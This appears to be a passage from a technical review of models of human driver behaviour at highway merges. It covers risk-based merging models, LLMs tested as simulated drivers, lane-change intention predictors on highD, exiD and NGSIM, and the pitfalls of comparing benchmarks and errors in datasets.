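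Game models remain in use. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists recent merging models of both kinds, as well as Stackelberg games, in which one driver commits to an action and the other responds. It notes that a Nash model may fail to capture courtesy unless its designers build it in.

### Communication through motion and perceived risk

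Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), of the Delft group, argue in *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions* that game models leave out communication and usually offer only discrete actions, such as merging or yielding. They assume instead that drivers communicate their plans through the motion of their cars, and change a plan only when it seems too risky.

In *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023), each simulated driver plans a constant acceleration for the next 6 seconds that keeps the car close to the driver's preferred speed without much effort. The driver also observes the other car's position, speed and acceleration, with some error in the speed, and uses them to predict a range of probable positions for that car at each quarter of a second. The range is wider if the other car has recently accelerated and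 braked inconsistently. The perceived risk is the probability that the two cars will overlap if the driver keeps to the plan.

If the risk exceeds an upper threshold, the driver chooses a new acceleration that reduces it. Once the risk has stayed below a lower threshold for 1.6 seconds, the driver returns to the preferred speed. The thresholds differ between people and depend on the cars' relative position and speed, so the driver behind has more reason to act.

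The model can explain repeated yielding by one driver without assuming that the other is rude. In one pair, the left driver did most of the adjusting while the right driver barely reacted. The model gives the left driver an upper risk threshold of 0.49 and the right driver one of 0.63. As the risk rises, the left driver reaches their threshold first and acts. That lowers the risk for both, so the right driver has no need to respond.

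In 990 simulated trials, the model produced 29 collisions, compared with 28 among the human drivers. Its average gap was 4.8 m, compared with 4.5 m for the humans. It also reproduced both effects on who goes first, although the speed effect was too weak. In a few trials, a simulated driver switched from accelerating to braking just as the other had begun to brake, and then came to a complete stop, which no human driver did.

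The agreement is encouraging, but the model has not been tested on new drivers. The group estimated each person's thresholds from the first second of the same trials and tuned some other parameters by hand. The straight-line speed traces are weak evidence for the model, because it allows only constant planned accelerations between decisions. If the model is right, an autonomous car that keeps changing its acceleration is harder for the other driver to predict.

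### Language models as simulated drivers

Developers also need simulated human drivers to test autonomous cars against. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov, 2026) tested two language models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the human drivers in the Delft task, without training them for it.

Two copies of the same model each controlled one car. Once per simulated second, each copy received a written description of the cars' speeds and positions, their recent motion and its own previous plan. The instructions were to avoid collisions, behave like a human, keep a cautious distance and reassess regularly. Each copy had to choose whether to merge first or yield, then give accelerations for the next 4 seconds. The simulator carried out the first second of this plan before requesting a new one. Each model completed 110 trials.

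The headway and speed effects in this table are coefficients of the same kind as in the formula above.

| | Humans | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of headway advantage, per metre | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.50 |
| Effect of speed advantage, per m/s | −3.30 | −0.57 (not significant) | +2.12 |
| Average gap at the merge point | 3.85 m | 9.28 m | 3.84 m |
| Trials ending in a collision | 2.8% | 0% | 25.5% |
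| Trials in which both drivers clearly changed speed | 53% | 94.5% | 42.7% |

The human gap is smaller here than the 4.5 m in the earlier analysis of the same experiment. Both language models, like people, were more likely to merge first when they had a headway advantage. Both also produced speed traces made up of straight lines, although the once-a-second schedule may have contributed to this. Neither reproduced the human speed effect. Speed had no clear effect with o3, and with Gemini the faster car was more likely to go first even when the projected headway was equal.

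Gemini's cars left almost the same average gap as human drivers but collided nine times as often. The average excludes collisions, so it can be close to the human average even when a quarter of the merges end in a crash. The o3 drivers never collided, but they left more than twice the human gap and almost always adjusted their speed together, so an autonomous car tested among them would meet unusually accommodating drivers.

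Mohammad and colleagues then removed one element of the prompt at a time. When they removed either the previous plan or the requirement to choose between merging and yielding, o3 showed the human speed effect, but its average gap remained above 9 m. Without the instruction to reassess, headway no longer affected which o3 car went first. Gemini did not show the human speed effect after any of the removals. Its collision rate fell to 14.5% without the instruction to behave like a human, but rose to 38% without the record of recent motion. A prompt that makes one model more human-like may therefore not work for another, and developers would have to check each combination of model and prompt against human data.

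### How far the results apply to real roads

The Delft drivers could only change speed on the way to a fixed merge point. Drivers on a real slip road have a stretch of road on which to merge, and they can also steer, signal and respond to other traffic. The Delft drivers saw both cars from above, which makes distances and speeds easier to judge than from behind a windscreen. Both gained control at the same moment, whereas drivers on a road may notice each other at different times. Siebinga and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of right-of-way rules may have exaggerated the effects of position and speed.

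The participants were in no danger, and they collided in almost 3% of trials, which suggests that they took more risks than they would on a motorway, as the researchers acknowledge. Most also knew their partner beforehand, and each merged with that person 110 times, so familiarity may have made them more courteous.

The group is more confident that real drivers also keep their acceleration constant between distinct moments of change, because earlier research found this pattern among truck drivers in traffic. *Modeling Human Driver Behavior During Highway Merging* (Siebinga, Mohammad and Zgonnikov, 2025) has since applied the risk-based approach to highway merging. The formula for who goes first has a narrower range, because it is based on cars travelling at about 36 km/h with a speed difference of at most 0.8 m/s. In the motorway scene, the follower was 8 m/s faster than the lane changer.

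## Recognising a lane change before it starts: tests on German motorway data

The drivers in the Delft simulator knew that the other car was going to merge. On a motorway, an autonomous car must first recognise that a neighbouring car is about to change lane. This task is called intention prediction. The autonomous car is the observer, and often the new follower.

Kumar, Perrollaz and colleagues (2013), in *Learning-based approach for online lane change intention prediction*, combined a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, with a Bayesian filter, which updates probabilities as observations arrive, to predict lane changes. Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026), in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, tested newer classifiers inside such a filter. They measured accuracy, how early and how steadily the filter recognises lane changes, whether its probabilities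 are calibrated, and how missing observations affect it.

### The recordings and the three classes

The group used highD, the drone recordings of straight motorway near Cologne, made in daylight and sunny weather. According to *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), drivers don't notice the drone, whereas a measurement car with a conspicuous roof sensor could influence the traffic around it. Each recording covers more than 400 m of road, so a car at 33 m/s is in view for about 12 seconds.

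At each frame (25 per second), the filter gives a probability to each of three classes: over the next h seconds, the vehicle keeps its lane, changes to the left, or changes to the right. Kılınç and colleagues tested horizons h from 1 to 6 seconds, counting back from when the vehicle crosses the lane line.

Sixteen measurements describe each frame. Four are the observed vehicle's speed and acceleration, both along the road and sideways. The other twelve are the distances and relative speeds of six neighbours: the vehicles ahead and behind in its own lane, the lane to the left and the lane to the right. If the vehicle changes lane, two of these neighbours become its new leader and follower. Adding measurements of the vehicles alongside did not improve the predictions.

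### How the filter updates its estimate

The filter starts with a prior of one third for each class. For every new frame it then calculates

new P(i) = (1/Z) × P(observation | i) × Σⱼ P(i | j) × old P(j).

P(i | j) is the transition probability, the chance that a vehicle in class j at one frame is in class i at the next. The group estimated these values from the recordings. P(observation | i) is the likelihood, or how probable the sixteen measurements are for a vehicle in class i. Dividing by Z makes the three results add up to 1. These posterior probabilities become the old probabilities for the next frame.

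In an example with invented figures, the filter currently assigns a probability of 80% to keeping the lane, 15% to a left change and 5% to a right change. From one frame to the next, a vehicle has a 98% chance of staying in its class. A lane-keeping vehicle's chance of moving to another class is 1% for each, and a vehicle in either lane-change class has a 2% chance of returning to lane keeping. The transition step changes the filter's probabilities only slightly, to 78.8%, 15.5% and 5.7%.

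In the new frame, the vehicle drifts left. This drift is four times as likely before a left change as during lane keeping, and half as likely before a right change. Multiplying each class's prior probability by its relative likelihood gives 0.788 for lane keeping, 0.620 for a left change and 0.029 for a right change. Dividing by the sum gives 55%, 43% and 2%, so lane keeping is still the most probable class. A second frame with the same likelihoods would raise the left change to 75%, so the prediction changes only if the drift persists.

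Kılınç and colleagues obtained the likelihoods in two ways. The first, a Gaussian mixture, describes the measurements typical of each class as a sum of three bell-shaped distributions. The second, gradient boosting, builds a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. It outputs the probability of a class given the observation, but the filter requires the probability of the observation given the class. The group therefore divided the output by the share of that class in the training data, which by Bayes' theorem gives a number proportional to the likelihood.

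The derivation assumes that successive frames are independent once the class is known. But frames 0.04 seconds apart are almost identical, so the filter partly counts the same evidence twice, which tends to push its probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The group acknowledges that the assumption holds only approximately. In most tests, the filter used only the last 0.4 seconds of data, or ten frames.

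### Accuracy from one to six seconds

The table shows the percentage of test samples classified correctly when half of them are lane keeping. The last column comes from *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers* (2025), in which De Cristofaro, Hofbaur and colleagues trained a transformer, a neural network that relates all the frames in a sequence to one another.

| Horizon | Filter with Gaussian mixture | Filter with gradient boosting | Transformer |
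|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 95.1 | 99.5 | – |
| 2 s | 98.0 | 99.2 | – |
| 3 s | 96.6 | 98.6 | 96.7 |
| 4 s | 91.7 | 95.2 | 92.5 |
| 5 s | 80.0 | 91.8 | 87.8 |
| 6 s | 80.6 | 89.2 | 83.9 |

The filter with gradient boosting scored higher than the transformer at every prediction horizon they had in common, although the two groups used different test samples. Small differences in score mean little because the main evaluation set contained about 480 samples, which makes a score of 95% uncertain by about two percentage points either way.

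For most other tests, the group used equal numbers of examples from all three classes and reported balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages recognised in each class. At a horizon of 4 seconds, the best version with gradient boosting recognised 98.3% of lane keeping, 94.4% of left changes and 90.8% of right changes. Most of its errors were lane changes that it classified as lane keeping.

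### Movement that has already begun

High accuracy at these horizons does not show that the filter can anticipate a driver's decision. A lane change by a car in highD takes 5.7 seconds on average. If the car crosses the line about halfway through, it has been moving sideways for almost 3 seconds by then. Kılınç and colleagues drew their test frames at random from the last 4 seconds before a lane change, so by this estimate the vehicle had already begun moving sideways in roughly seven out of ten of them.

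The results for a simple rule support this interpretation. The rule predicts a lane change whenever the vehicle's sideways speed exceeds a threshold. It was not the least accurate method tested at horizons of 1 and 2 seconds, but it was at 3 seconds or more, and it fell further behind as the horizon grew. Detecting movement is still useful to a car that has to brake for a cut-in, but it gives less warning than recognising an intention.

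Before a vehicle moves sideways, the signs of a lane change are mainly in the surrounding traffic, such as a slow truck ahead and a usable gap in the next lane. MOBIL uses the same information. Adding measurements of neighbouring vehicles generally improved the gradient boosting version, especially at longer horizons. At 4 seconds, however, the Gaussian mixture had a balanced accuracy of 91.0% using only the vehicle's own motion and 89.8% using all sixteen measurements. The group attributes this drop to the difficulty of fitting Gaussian mixtures to many measurements at once.

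The class behind the 89.2% at 6 seconds includes every frame in the last 6 seconds, even those in which the vehicle is about to cross the line, so the figure does not mean that the filter recognises nine out of ten lane changes 6 seconds ahead.

### Lead time and false alarms

For a planner, the warning time before the crossing and the number of false alarms matter more. Kılınç and colleagues therefore set the alarm threshold so that at most 5% of lane-keeping vehicles triggered an alarm at any point while in view. They measured lead time in two ways. First-touch lead time starts when the predicted probability of the correct direction first reaches the threshold, even if it drops again. Sustained lead time starts when that probability reaches the threshold and stays at or above it until the crossing.

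By the first-touch measure, the filter did little better than the same gradient boosting classifier applied to each frame separately. A third version, which received several past frames as a single input, caught more lane changes at long lead times, but still very few. By the sustained measure, the filter caught more lane changes than either alternative at required lead times of up to about 3 seconds. Looking back over only 0.2 seconds considerably improved sustained recognition one second ahead.

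The filter also changed its prediction less often. The flip rate is the share of consecutive frame pairs in which the predicted class changes. With gradient boosting, the filter's flip rate was about a third lower than that of the version that took several frames as input, at similar accuracy. Using the vehicle's whole history lowered the flip rate further and reduced accuracy by less than 1% compared with no look-back. A planner that receives fewer contradictory predictions has less reason to brake and release repeatedly.

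A false-alarm rate of 5% can produce many false alarms because lane changes are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 vehicles change lane and the predictor detects 9 of them. A 5% false-alarm rate among the other 90 adds 4.5 false alarms on average, so a third of all alarms are false. If only 5 of 100 vehicles change lane and the predictor again detects 90% of them, there are 4.5 correct alarms and 4.75 false ones. The motorway recordings are closer to the second case, since Krajewski and colleagues counted 5,600 complete lane changes among 110,000 vehicles.

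The rate also depends on how long each vehicle is in view. If false alarms are spread evenly over time, a rate of 5% per 12-second passage amounts to one false alarm every four minutes for each neighbouring vehicle the car monitors. A planner that brakes firmly at every alarm would often slow down unnecessarily. If it receives a reliable probability instead, it can ease off slightly when a lane change is possible and brake when it becomes likely.

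### Calibrated for which traffic?

To test calibration, Kılınç and colleagues sorted the predictions into ten bins by their probability of a lane change. In each bin, they compared the average predicted probability with the share of vehicles that changed lane. The expected calibration error is the average difference, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. It was 0.093 for the Gaussian mixture and 0.056 for gradient boosting. Gradient boosting had larger errors at predicted probabilities between 20% and 40%, where lane changes were much more frequent than predicted.

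The group then tried three corrections, and isotonic regression worked best. It uses a separate set of vehicles to fit a step function that converts predicted probabilities into observed frequencies without changing their order. The calibration error fell to 0.036 for the Gaussian mixture and 0.022 for gradient boosting, and accuracy barely changed.

However, two thirds of the samples in this evaluation precede a lane change, while very few do in ordinary traffic. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-scenario highway lane-change intention prediction*, found that at a 3-second horizon, highD contains about 80 lane-keeping samples for every left change and every right change.

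This difference can make a predicted probability far too high for ordinary traffic. Suppose a predicted probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, is exactly right for the test set. The odds of a lane change in the test set are 2 to 1 before any observation, so the observation has multiplied them by 4.5. In traffic with 80 lane-keeping samples for every two lane changes, the initial odds are 1 to 40, and the same observation raises the probability to only about 10%. Developers therefore have to calibrate a predictor on traffic with realistic proportions of lane changes, or correct its probabilities for the difference.

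### When neighbours disappear from view

A drone records every vehicle from above, but a car's sensors miss those hidden behind others. Kılınç and colleagues simulated this occlusion by deleting neighbouring vehicles at random, either frame by frame or for about a second at a time. A Gaussian mixture can leave missing measurements out of the calculation, but the gradient boosting version needs substitute values.

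Repeating the last observed value was the best way to fill in missing neighbour observations. With 80% of them missing, balanced accuracy fell only from 94.5% to 94.1%. Substituting the values that normally indicate an empty position lowered it from 94.3% to 92.0%. That method also makes a hidden vehicle look like free space, so the predictor could treat a blocked lane as available.

The Gaussian mixture improved from 89.8% to 92.2% as measurements of neighbouring vehicles went missing, because it had fewer measurements to handle. The predictions are therefore robust partly because they depend little on the neighbours. The filter's memory mattered more when measurements of the observed vehicle's own motion were missing too. In that test, lengthening the look-back to 3.2 seconds or more raised balanced accuracy from about 65% to about 85%.

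### Physics-informed models on motorways and ramps

Shi, Lin and colleagues also used gradient boosting, but gave it about 100 measurements, including time headway, TTC and indicators of safe gaps. They call the model physics-informed because these inputs come from vehicle motion and traffic safety theory. They also constrained it so that, for example, more safe gaps could not lower the predicted probability of a lane change.

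On highD, this model was 99.8% accurate at a horizon of 1 second. A program that never predicted a lane change would be 99.2% accurate, because there were about 250 lane-keeping samples for each left change and each right change. The gap is much larger in macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three classes, where the model scored 0.936 and the program would score about 0.33.

The group also tested the model on exiD, a set of drone recordings from seven German motorway interchanges, where vehicles join and leave. At 3 seconds, macro F1 was 0.782 on exiD and 0.876 on highD. A snapshot of the traffic is less informative near a ramp because gaps open and close quickly.

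A later model by Shi, Xie and colleagues, in *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction*, therefore includes how such measurements change over time. It estimates, for example, how long a gap will remain usable and subtracts the time the vehicle would need to change lanes. It combines these estimates with patterns that a neural network learns from the recorded motion. At 3 seconds, macro F1 rose to 0.853 on exiD and, by a smaller margin, to 0.887 on highD. Removing the estimates of whether a lane change was feasible lowered the exiD score to 0.826, the largest drop from removing any one group of inputs. A transformer trained only on the recorded motion scored 0.652. These results suggest information about gaps helps more near ramps than on straight motorway.

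Byun and Kong (2026) also combined physics and learning in *DNC-IMM*. They ran three motion models in parallel, one each for keeping the lane, moving left and moving right, and compared their predictions with the observed motion. A neural network adjusted the transition probabilities and likelihoods according to the surrounding traffic. On highD, macro F1 was 0.973, 0.957 and 0.880 at 1, 2 and 3 seconds before the crossing. Without the network, it was between 0.45 and 0.54.

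The network cannot choose a class directly, so Byun and Kong argue that the method remains interpretable. However, the network can still change the relative likelihood of two manoeuvres by a factor of up to about 55. A developer can see which correction changed a prediction, but not necessarily why the network made that correction.

### Why the scores do not compare

All the scores in this table are for highD and a horizon of 3 seconds, but they come from different tests.

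| Study | Time zero | Frames that count as a lane change | Separation of training and test data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kılınç and colleagues, gradient boosting | Line crossing | Any in the last 3 s | By vehicle | 98.6% accuracy |
| De Cristofaro and colleagues, transformer | Line crossing | Any in the last 3 s | By sample | 96.7% accuracy |
| Byun and Kong | Line crossing | Exactly 3 s before | By recording | 0.880 macro F1 |
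| Shi and colleagues, first model | Start of sideways drift | Any in the last 3 s | By location | 99.1% accuracy, 0.876 macro F1 |
| Shi and colleagues, later model | Start of sideways drift | Any in the last 3 s | By location | 99.2% accuracy, 0.887 macro F1 |

Both Shi studies define a lane change as starting when the vehicle is at least 0.2 m from the lane centre and keeps drifting for half a second. In an average lane change, this is perhaps two seconds before the vehicle crosses the line. A prediction made one second before this starting point may therefore be as early as one made three seconds before the crossing. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework for Scene-level Lane-Change Intention* (2026), which covers forecasts for several vehicles at once, also measures prediction time back from the start of the manoeuvre.

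Testing on any frame from the 3 seconds before a lane change is easier than testing only on the frame exactly 3 seconds before it, because later frames show clearer movement. De Cristofaro, Hofbaur and colleagues still prefer to use the whole interval, since a network trained for one instant may fail to recognise the same lane change earlier or later.

How researchers split the data into training and test sets matters because a predictor can learn the peculiarities of a site. If they split it by vehicle, one of two cars driving side by side can end up in the training set and the other in the test set. Splitting by location tests the predictor on roads it was not trained on.

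Byun and Kong's comparison shows how much the set-up can affect a model's score. They report 0.980 for Shi's first model at a horizon of 1 second, while its developers reported 0.936. That difference is several times larger than any Byun and Kong found between Shi's method and their own. At 3 seconds, they report 0.880 for their method and 0.879 for Shi's, which is too close to establish that either is better.

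A model that predicts lane changes well in one country may do worse in another. De Cristofaro, Lex and colleagues (2025), in *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations using a Transformer*, trained transformers on exiD and on similar recordings from Hong Kong, mirroring the traffic to account for driving on the left. With a horizon of 4 seconds, accuracy was 85.4% when the training and test data came from the same dataset and 71.9% when they came from different ones. Always predicting lane keeping would have scored 50%. Training on both datasets raised accuracy to up to 86.8%, so one model can work in both places if it is trained on examples from each.

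## Forecasting several interacting vehicles together: tests at American motorway sites

The predictors tested on German motorways classify one vehicle at a time and use its neighbours only as context. But a lane change also affects what those neighbours do next. In *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework*, Asamoah, Kyem and colleagues (2026) therefore forecast the intentions and paths of up to six vehicles together. They tested their model mainly on recordings of two Californian motorways, I-80 and US-101. The autonomous car is again the observer, but a merging car could use the same forecasts because they include the vehicle that would be behind it after the merge.

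### When separate forecasts collide

Suppose a driver wants to change lanes in front of another car, and two outcomes are equally common. Either the driver changes lanes and the other car brakes, or the driver waits and the other car holds its speed. A predictor that treats the vehicles separately can correctly give a 50% chance of the lane change and a 50% chance of the braking. A planner that combines these forecasts as if they were independent would then give a 25% chance that the driver changes lanes while the other car holds its speed, which would put both cars in the same place and never happens in this example.

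Asamoah and colleagues describe two earlier attempts to avoid such contradictions. Scene Transformer (2021) forecasts all the road users in a scene with one model, and JFP (2023) checks whether the candidate paths of each pair of them are compatible. Both forecast paths but do not label lane changes.

### From grids to attention

A simple predictor assigns neighbouring vehicles to fixed positions, such as ahead and behind in each lane. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *Lane Change Prediction for Autonomous Driving With Transferred Trajectory Interaction* that this requires either a fixed number of neighbours or virtual vehicles to fill the empty positions, and that the virtual vehicles add noise.

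Social pooling, introduced in 2016 in a model of pedestrians, can handle any number of neighbours. A neural network condenses each person's past motion into a list of numbers. The predictor then lays a grid around one person and adds up the lists of the neighbours in each cell. A 2018 version for motorway traffic processes the grid with a convolutional network, which takes account of how the neighbours are arranged.

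A graph needs no grid. Each vehicle is a node, and a directed edge runs from one vehicle to another that it might influence. Attention determines how much each neighbour contributes. The network calculates a score eⱼ for neighbour j from the states of both vehicles and the relation between them, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

αⱼ = exp(eⱼ) ÷ [exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(eₙ)].

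In the motorway scene, the lane changer is travelling at 25 m/s, the new leader is pulling away at 8 m/s and the new follower is closing at 8 m/s. Suppose a trained network gives the leader a score of 0.5 and the follower a score of 1.6. The exponentials of these scores are 1.65 and 4.95, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.25 and 0.75. If each neighbour contributed only its closing speed, −8 for the leader and 8 for the follower, a plain average would be zero and hide the danger. The weighted sum is 0.25 × (−8) + 0.75 × 8 = 4 m/s, which still reflects the approaching follower. Real networks combine long lists of numbers in this way and learn the scoring rule from data.

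### Inside the scene model

The model by Asamoah and colleagues uses 3 seconds of traffic data, at ten frames per second, to forecast the next 4 seconds. Each scene contains a reference vehicle and up to five of its nearest neighbours. A car in a middle lane can have six neighbours, one ahead and one behind in each of three lanes, so the model may omit one. If the lag gap is long, the omitted vehicle could be the one that would follow the car after it changes lanes.

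Each node contains a vehicle's speed, acceleration, lane and movement since the first frame. Edges connect vehicles in the same or adjacent lanes that are at most 100 m apart, and contain their distance, relative speed, lane relation and approximate time to collision. In each frame, the model runs three rounds of attention, so information can also reach a vehicle through a shared neighbour. Another attention step weights the 30 frames by how informative they are.

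For every vehicle, the model then gives probabilities of keeping the lane, moving left and moving right. It also calculates one path for each manoeuvre and averages the three:

forecast path = P(keep) × keep path + P(left) × left path + P(right) × right path.

When the model gives different manoeuvres similar probabilities, the average of their paths can be a path no driver would choose. If keeping the lane and moving 3.6 m to the left each have a probability of 50%, the average forecast ends 1.8 m to the left, on the lane line.

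Training penalises forecasts that place two vehicles within 2 m of each other. This discourages forecast collisions, but the output is still one path and one set of probabilities per vehicle. In the earlier example, it would not show a planner that the lane change and the follower's braking occur together. A follower counts as keeping its lane whether it makes room or closes the gap, whereas Chen and colleagues' study of lane changes after crashes has a separate output for yielding. Unlike a conditional prediction, the forecast also doesn't depend on the autonomous car's plan.

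### Intention results

The table gives F1 scores in percent for each manoeuvre.

| Time before lane change | I-80: keep | I-80: left | I-80: right | US-101: keep | US-101: left | US-101: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 93.7 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 94.1 | 92.3 | 89.7 |
| 2 s | 95.3 | 91.8 | 89.5 | 96.5 | 95.1 | 92.9 |
| 1 s | 96.9 | 93.7 | 91.3 | 97.9 | 97.2 | 94.6 |
| 0 s | 98.3 | 95.6 | 94.3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 96.2 |

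The strongest of eight competing methods scored about 2 points lower on I-80 and 3 to 4 points lower on US-101 at 3 seconds, but it recognised lane changes slightly better on I-80 at 0 seconds.

The group calls time zero the onset of the lane change but defines it as the first frame in which the vehicle is recorded in its new lane. The vehicle crosses the line at about that moment, so the later scores, like those in the German tests, largely reflect movement that has already begun.

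The choice of scenes also makes the task easier than ordinary driving. About half of the scenes on each Californian motorway centre on a vehicle that changes lane. The lane-keeping scenes come from periods at least 5 seconds away from any lane change, which excludes many ambiguous moments. Even so, the model sometimes mistook a slight sideways drift for a lane change. The group also excluded ramp lanes, so the results provide little evidence about merging from a slip road.

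The reported overall accuracy, 90.1% on I-80 and 91.0% on US-101, conflicts with the study's results for each manoeuvre. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the share of each manoeuvre that was recognised correctly, so it can't be lower than the smallest share, which is 90.2% on I-80 and 91.3% on US-101. At least one figure for each site must therefore be wrong, though the discrepancy is small and makes the model look slightly worse.

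### Position errors and predicted collisions

The study measures position errors by root mean square error (RMSE), which squares the distances before averaging them and then takes the square root. Large errors therefore count more than they do in the ADE. These are the errors on I-80 in metres:

| Forecast time | Constant velocity | GRIP++, an earlier graph model | Scene model |
|---|---|---|---|
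| 1 s | 1.23 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 2 s | 2.42 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| 3 s | 3.76 | 1.45 | 0.89 |
| 4 s | 4.98 | 2.14 | 1.34 |

On US-101, the scene model again had the lowest error at every forecast time, from 0.27 m at 1 second to 1.49 m at 4 seconds.

To test whether the paths were compatible, the group counted the scenes in which any two forecast positions came within 2 m of each other. The joint forecasts had such conflicts in 8.7% of scenes on I-80 and 9.3% on US-101, compared with 10.9% and 11.6% for GRIP++ and 16.4% and 17.1% for convolutional social pooling.

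The 2 m threshold misses many collisions within a lane, because two cars 4.5 m long already overlap when their positions are 4 m apart. The scene model also had an advantage on this measure, since its training penalty used the same threshold.

The group then built the model up one component at a time. The scores are averages over both motorways and all three manoeuvres.

| Component added | Mean F1 (%) |
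|---|---|
| None (one vehicle's own motion) | 61.8 |
| Data on other vehicles | 67.7 |
| Graph | 74.6 |
| Distances, relative speeds and TTC on the edges | 80.2 |
| Attention | 85.7 |
| Separate path for each manoeuvre | 88.6 |
| Collision penalty | 90.5 |

Information about the neighbours clearly helps, but the baseline was weak. On I-80, the baseline had an F1 score of 54.1% for right changes, while the support vector machine in the main comparison reached 68.6%. Some of the gain therefore only brings the model up to the level of an older method. The table also doesn't show whether the collision penalty prevents collisions, because the group reported only F1 scores for this test.

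The model may be too slow for use in a car. It took 168 milliseconds per scene on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, while a new frame arrives every 100 milliseconds.

### The dual-view model

A predictor that learns only from past interactions may forecast a lane change that would cause a collision. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Interaction-Aware Lane Change Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, therefore added what they call future interactions. One branch of their model processes the vehicles' past motion. The other calculates the time to collision (TTC), how long it has been below 2.5 seconds and by how much, and how unevenly the risk is spread among the surrounding vehicles.

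These measures represent the future explicitly, but they assume that every vehicle keeps its present velocity. They can show that a follower is on course to hit the lane changer, but not whether the follower will brake.

On the Californian recordings, about 97% to 98% of the lane changes the model predicted were real (precision), and it detected about the same share of the real lane changes (recall). The best competing model scored 86% to 88%, and the dual-view model without its risk branch 87% to 89%. Each lane-change sample ran from 2 seconds before the manoeuvre began to 4 seconds after, which means that much of the data showed a lane change already in progress.

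The group also selected 100 dangerous lane changes by hand. The full model classified 78% of them correctly, compared with 24% without the risk branch and 17% or less for two competing models. Random guessing among the three manoeuvres would be right about 33% of the time, so the selection seems to consist largely of cases that other predictors get wrong.

A later study with the same lead author casts doubt on the size of the improvement. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) retested the dual-view model in *KnowLCP* and found precision and recall of only 89% to 91% on the Californian data. That was no better than a 2023 model with two transformers, which the dual-view model had beaten by about 10 points in the original test. The studies used the same number of samples but divided them differently, which seems too small a change to explain the drop.

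The 2023 model's results also vary. For 3-second forecasts on highD, Asamoah and colleagues give it a position error of 3.56 m, while *KnowLCP* reports 1.11 m for lane changes and 1.01 m for lane keeping. So when developers retrain competing models themselves, their new model's lead is weak evidence that it is better.

### A lane-aware model for merge zones

*Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones* (Laughter, 2026) presents a graph model for merge zones, which the scene model leaves out. Each edge encodes whether the other vehicle is in the same lane, to the left, to the right or merging. The merging relation starts with a bonus meant to draw attention to those pairs, and training then adjusts the bonus.

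Laughter first trained the model on the Californian data and then on drone recordings of an expressway in Nanjing. The final test used 1,420 vehicles in free-flowing traffic at another merging section. The ADE was 0.865 m over 1 second, 2.518 m over 3 seconds and 5.034 m over 5 seconds, and the FDE at 5 seconds was 10.2 m. Laughter attributes the growth in error partly to the uncertain reactions of main-road drivers once a merging car has committed to a gap.

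The study includes no competing model, not even constant velocity, so we can't tell how much of the error comes from the difficulty of merging and how much from the weakness of the model. A rough calculation suggests that the model performs poorly over short periods. If a car accelerates at 1 m/s², a constant-velocity forecast is wrong by an average of only 0.19 m over the first second. For that error to reach the model's 0.865 m, the car would have to accelerate or brake at about 4.5 m/s², which is rare in free-flowing traffic. If the measured speeds are accurate, constant velocity would probably have been more accurate than the model over the first second. Over 5 seconds, an unforeseen acceleration of 1.2 m/s² would give constant velocity the same average error as the model, so either could be more accurate.

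The predicted paths were also incompatible with one another, with at least two vehicles coming within 2 m of each other in 95% to 97% of forecasts. Training on the Nanjing data reduced the ADE over 1 second from 4.1 m to 0.87 m but hardly changed this collision rate. Laughter had designed a training penalty for short TTCs but switched it off because it required too much computation.

On the Californian data, the ADE over 1 second was 17.4 m. A fault in the training or data processing is a more likely cause than measurement errors in the recordings, to which Laughter attributes the error and which the study deliberately left uncorrected. Even a forecast that a car travelling at 30 m/s would stop instantly would have an average error of only 16.5 m over that second. In the tests by Asamoah and colleagues, constant velocity had an error of 1.2 to 1.3 m on the same motorways.

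### Errors in the Californian recordings

The I-80 and US-101 recordings come from Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM), a US government programme that filmed traffic in 2005 and 2006. Researchers have since found serious errors in the NGSIM datasets, which the Federal Highway Administration had described as the "most detailed and accurate field data" in its *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset* (2006).

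Seven cameras on a 30-storey building filmed the I-80 site, and the NGSIM researchers assumed that each view began where the previous one ended. Coifman and Li (2024), in *Partial trajectory method to align and validate successive video cameras*, found that the views overlap by 1.1 to 3.7 m. The NGSIM data therefore include this distance twice, so vehicles appear to speed up as they pass from one camera to the next. A gap that spans the boundary also appears longer than it is, and a difference of that size could determine whether a driver accepts a gap.

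Other errors affect individual vehicles:

- In one sample of the data, more than 11% of accelerations exceed 3 m/s² in either direction, according to *Using Empirical Trajectory Data to Design Connected Autonomous Vehicle Controllers* (2020).
- *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models* (2014) lists negative speeds, negative gaps and sudden sideways jumps, which a predictor could mistake for the start of a lane change.
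- *Spatial-Temporal Map Vehicle Trajectory Detection Using Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) shows a vehicle that receives another vehicle's identity after changing lane.
- Krajewski and colleagues report collisions in the data that never took place.

Some apparent overlaps are real, because vehicles on I-80 sometimes travel side by side in the wide lane where the slip road joins.

In *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset* (2017), Coifman and Li concluded that cleaning the published data could not correct the errors. For the 2024 study, they tracked the I-80 vehicles again from the original video and captured 23% more vehicles.

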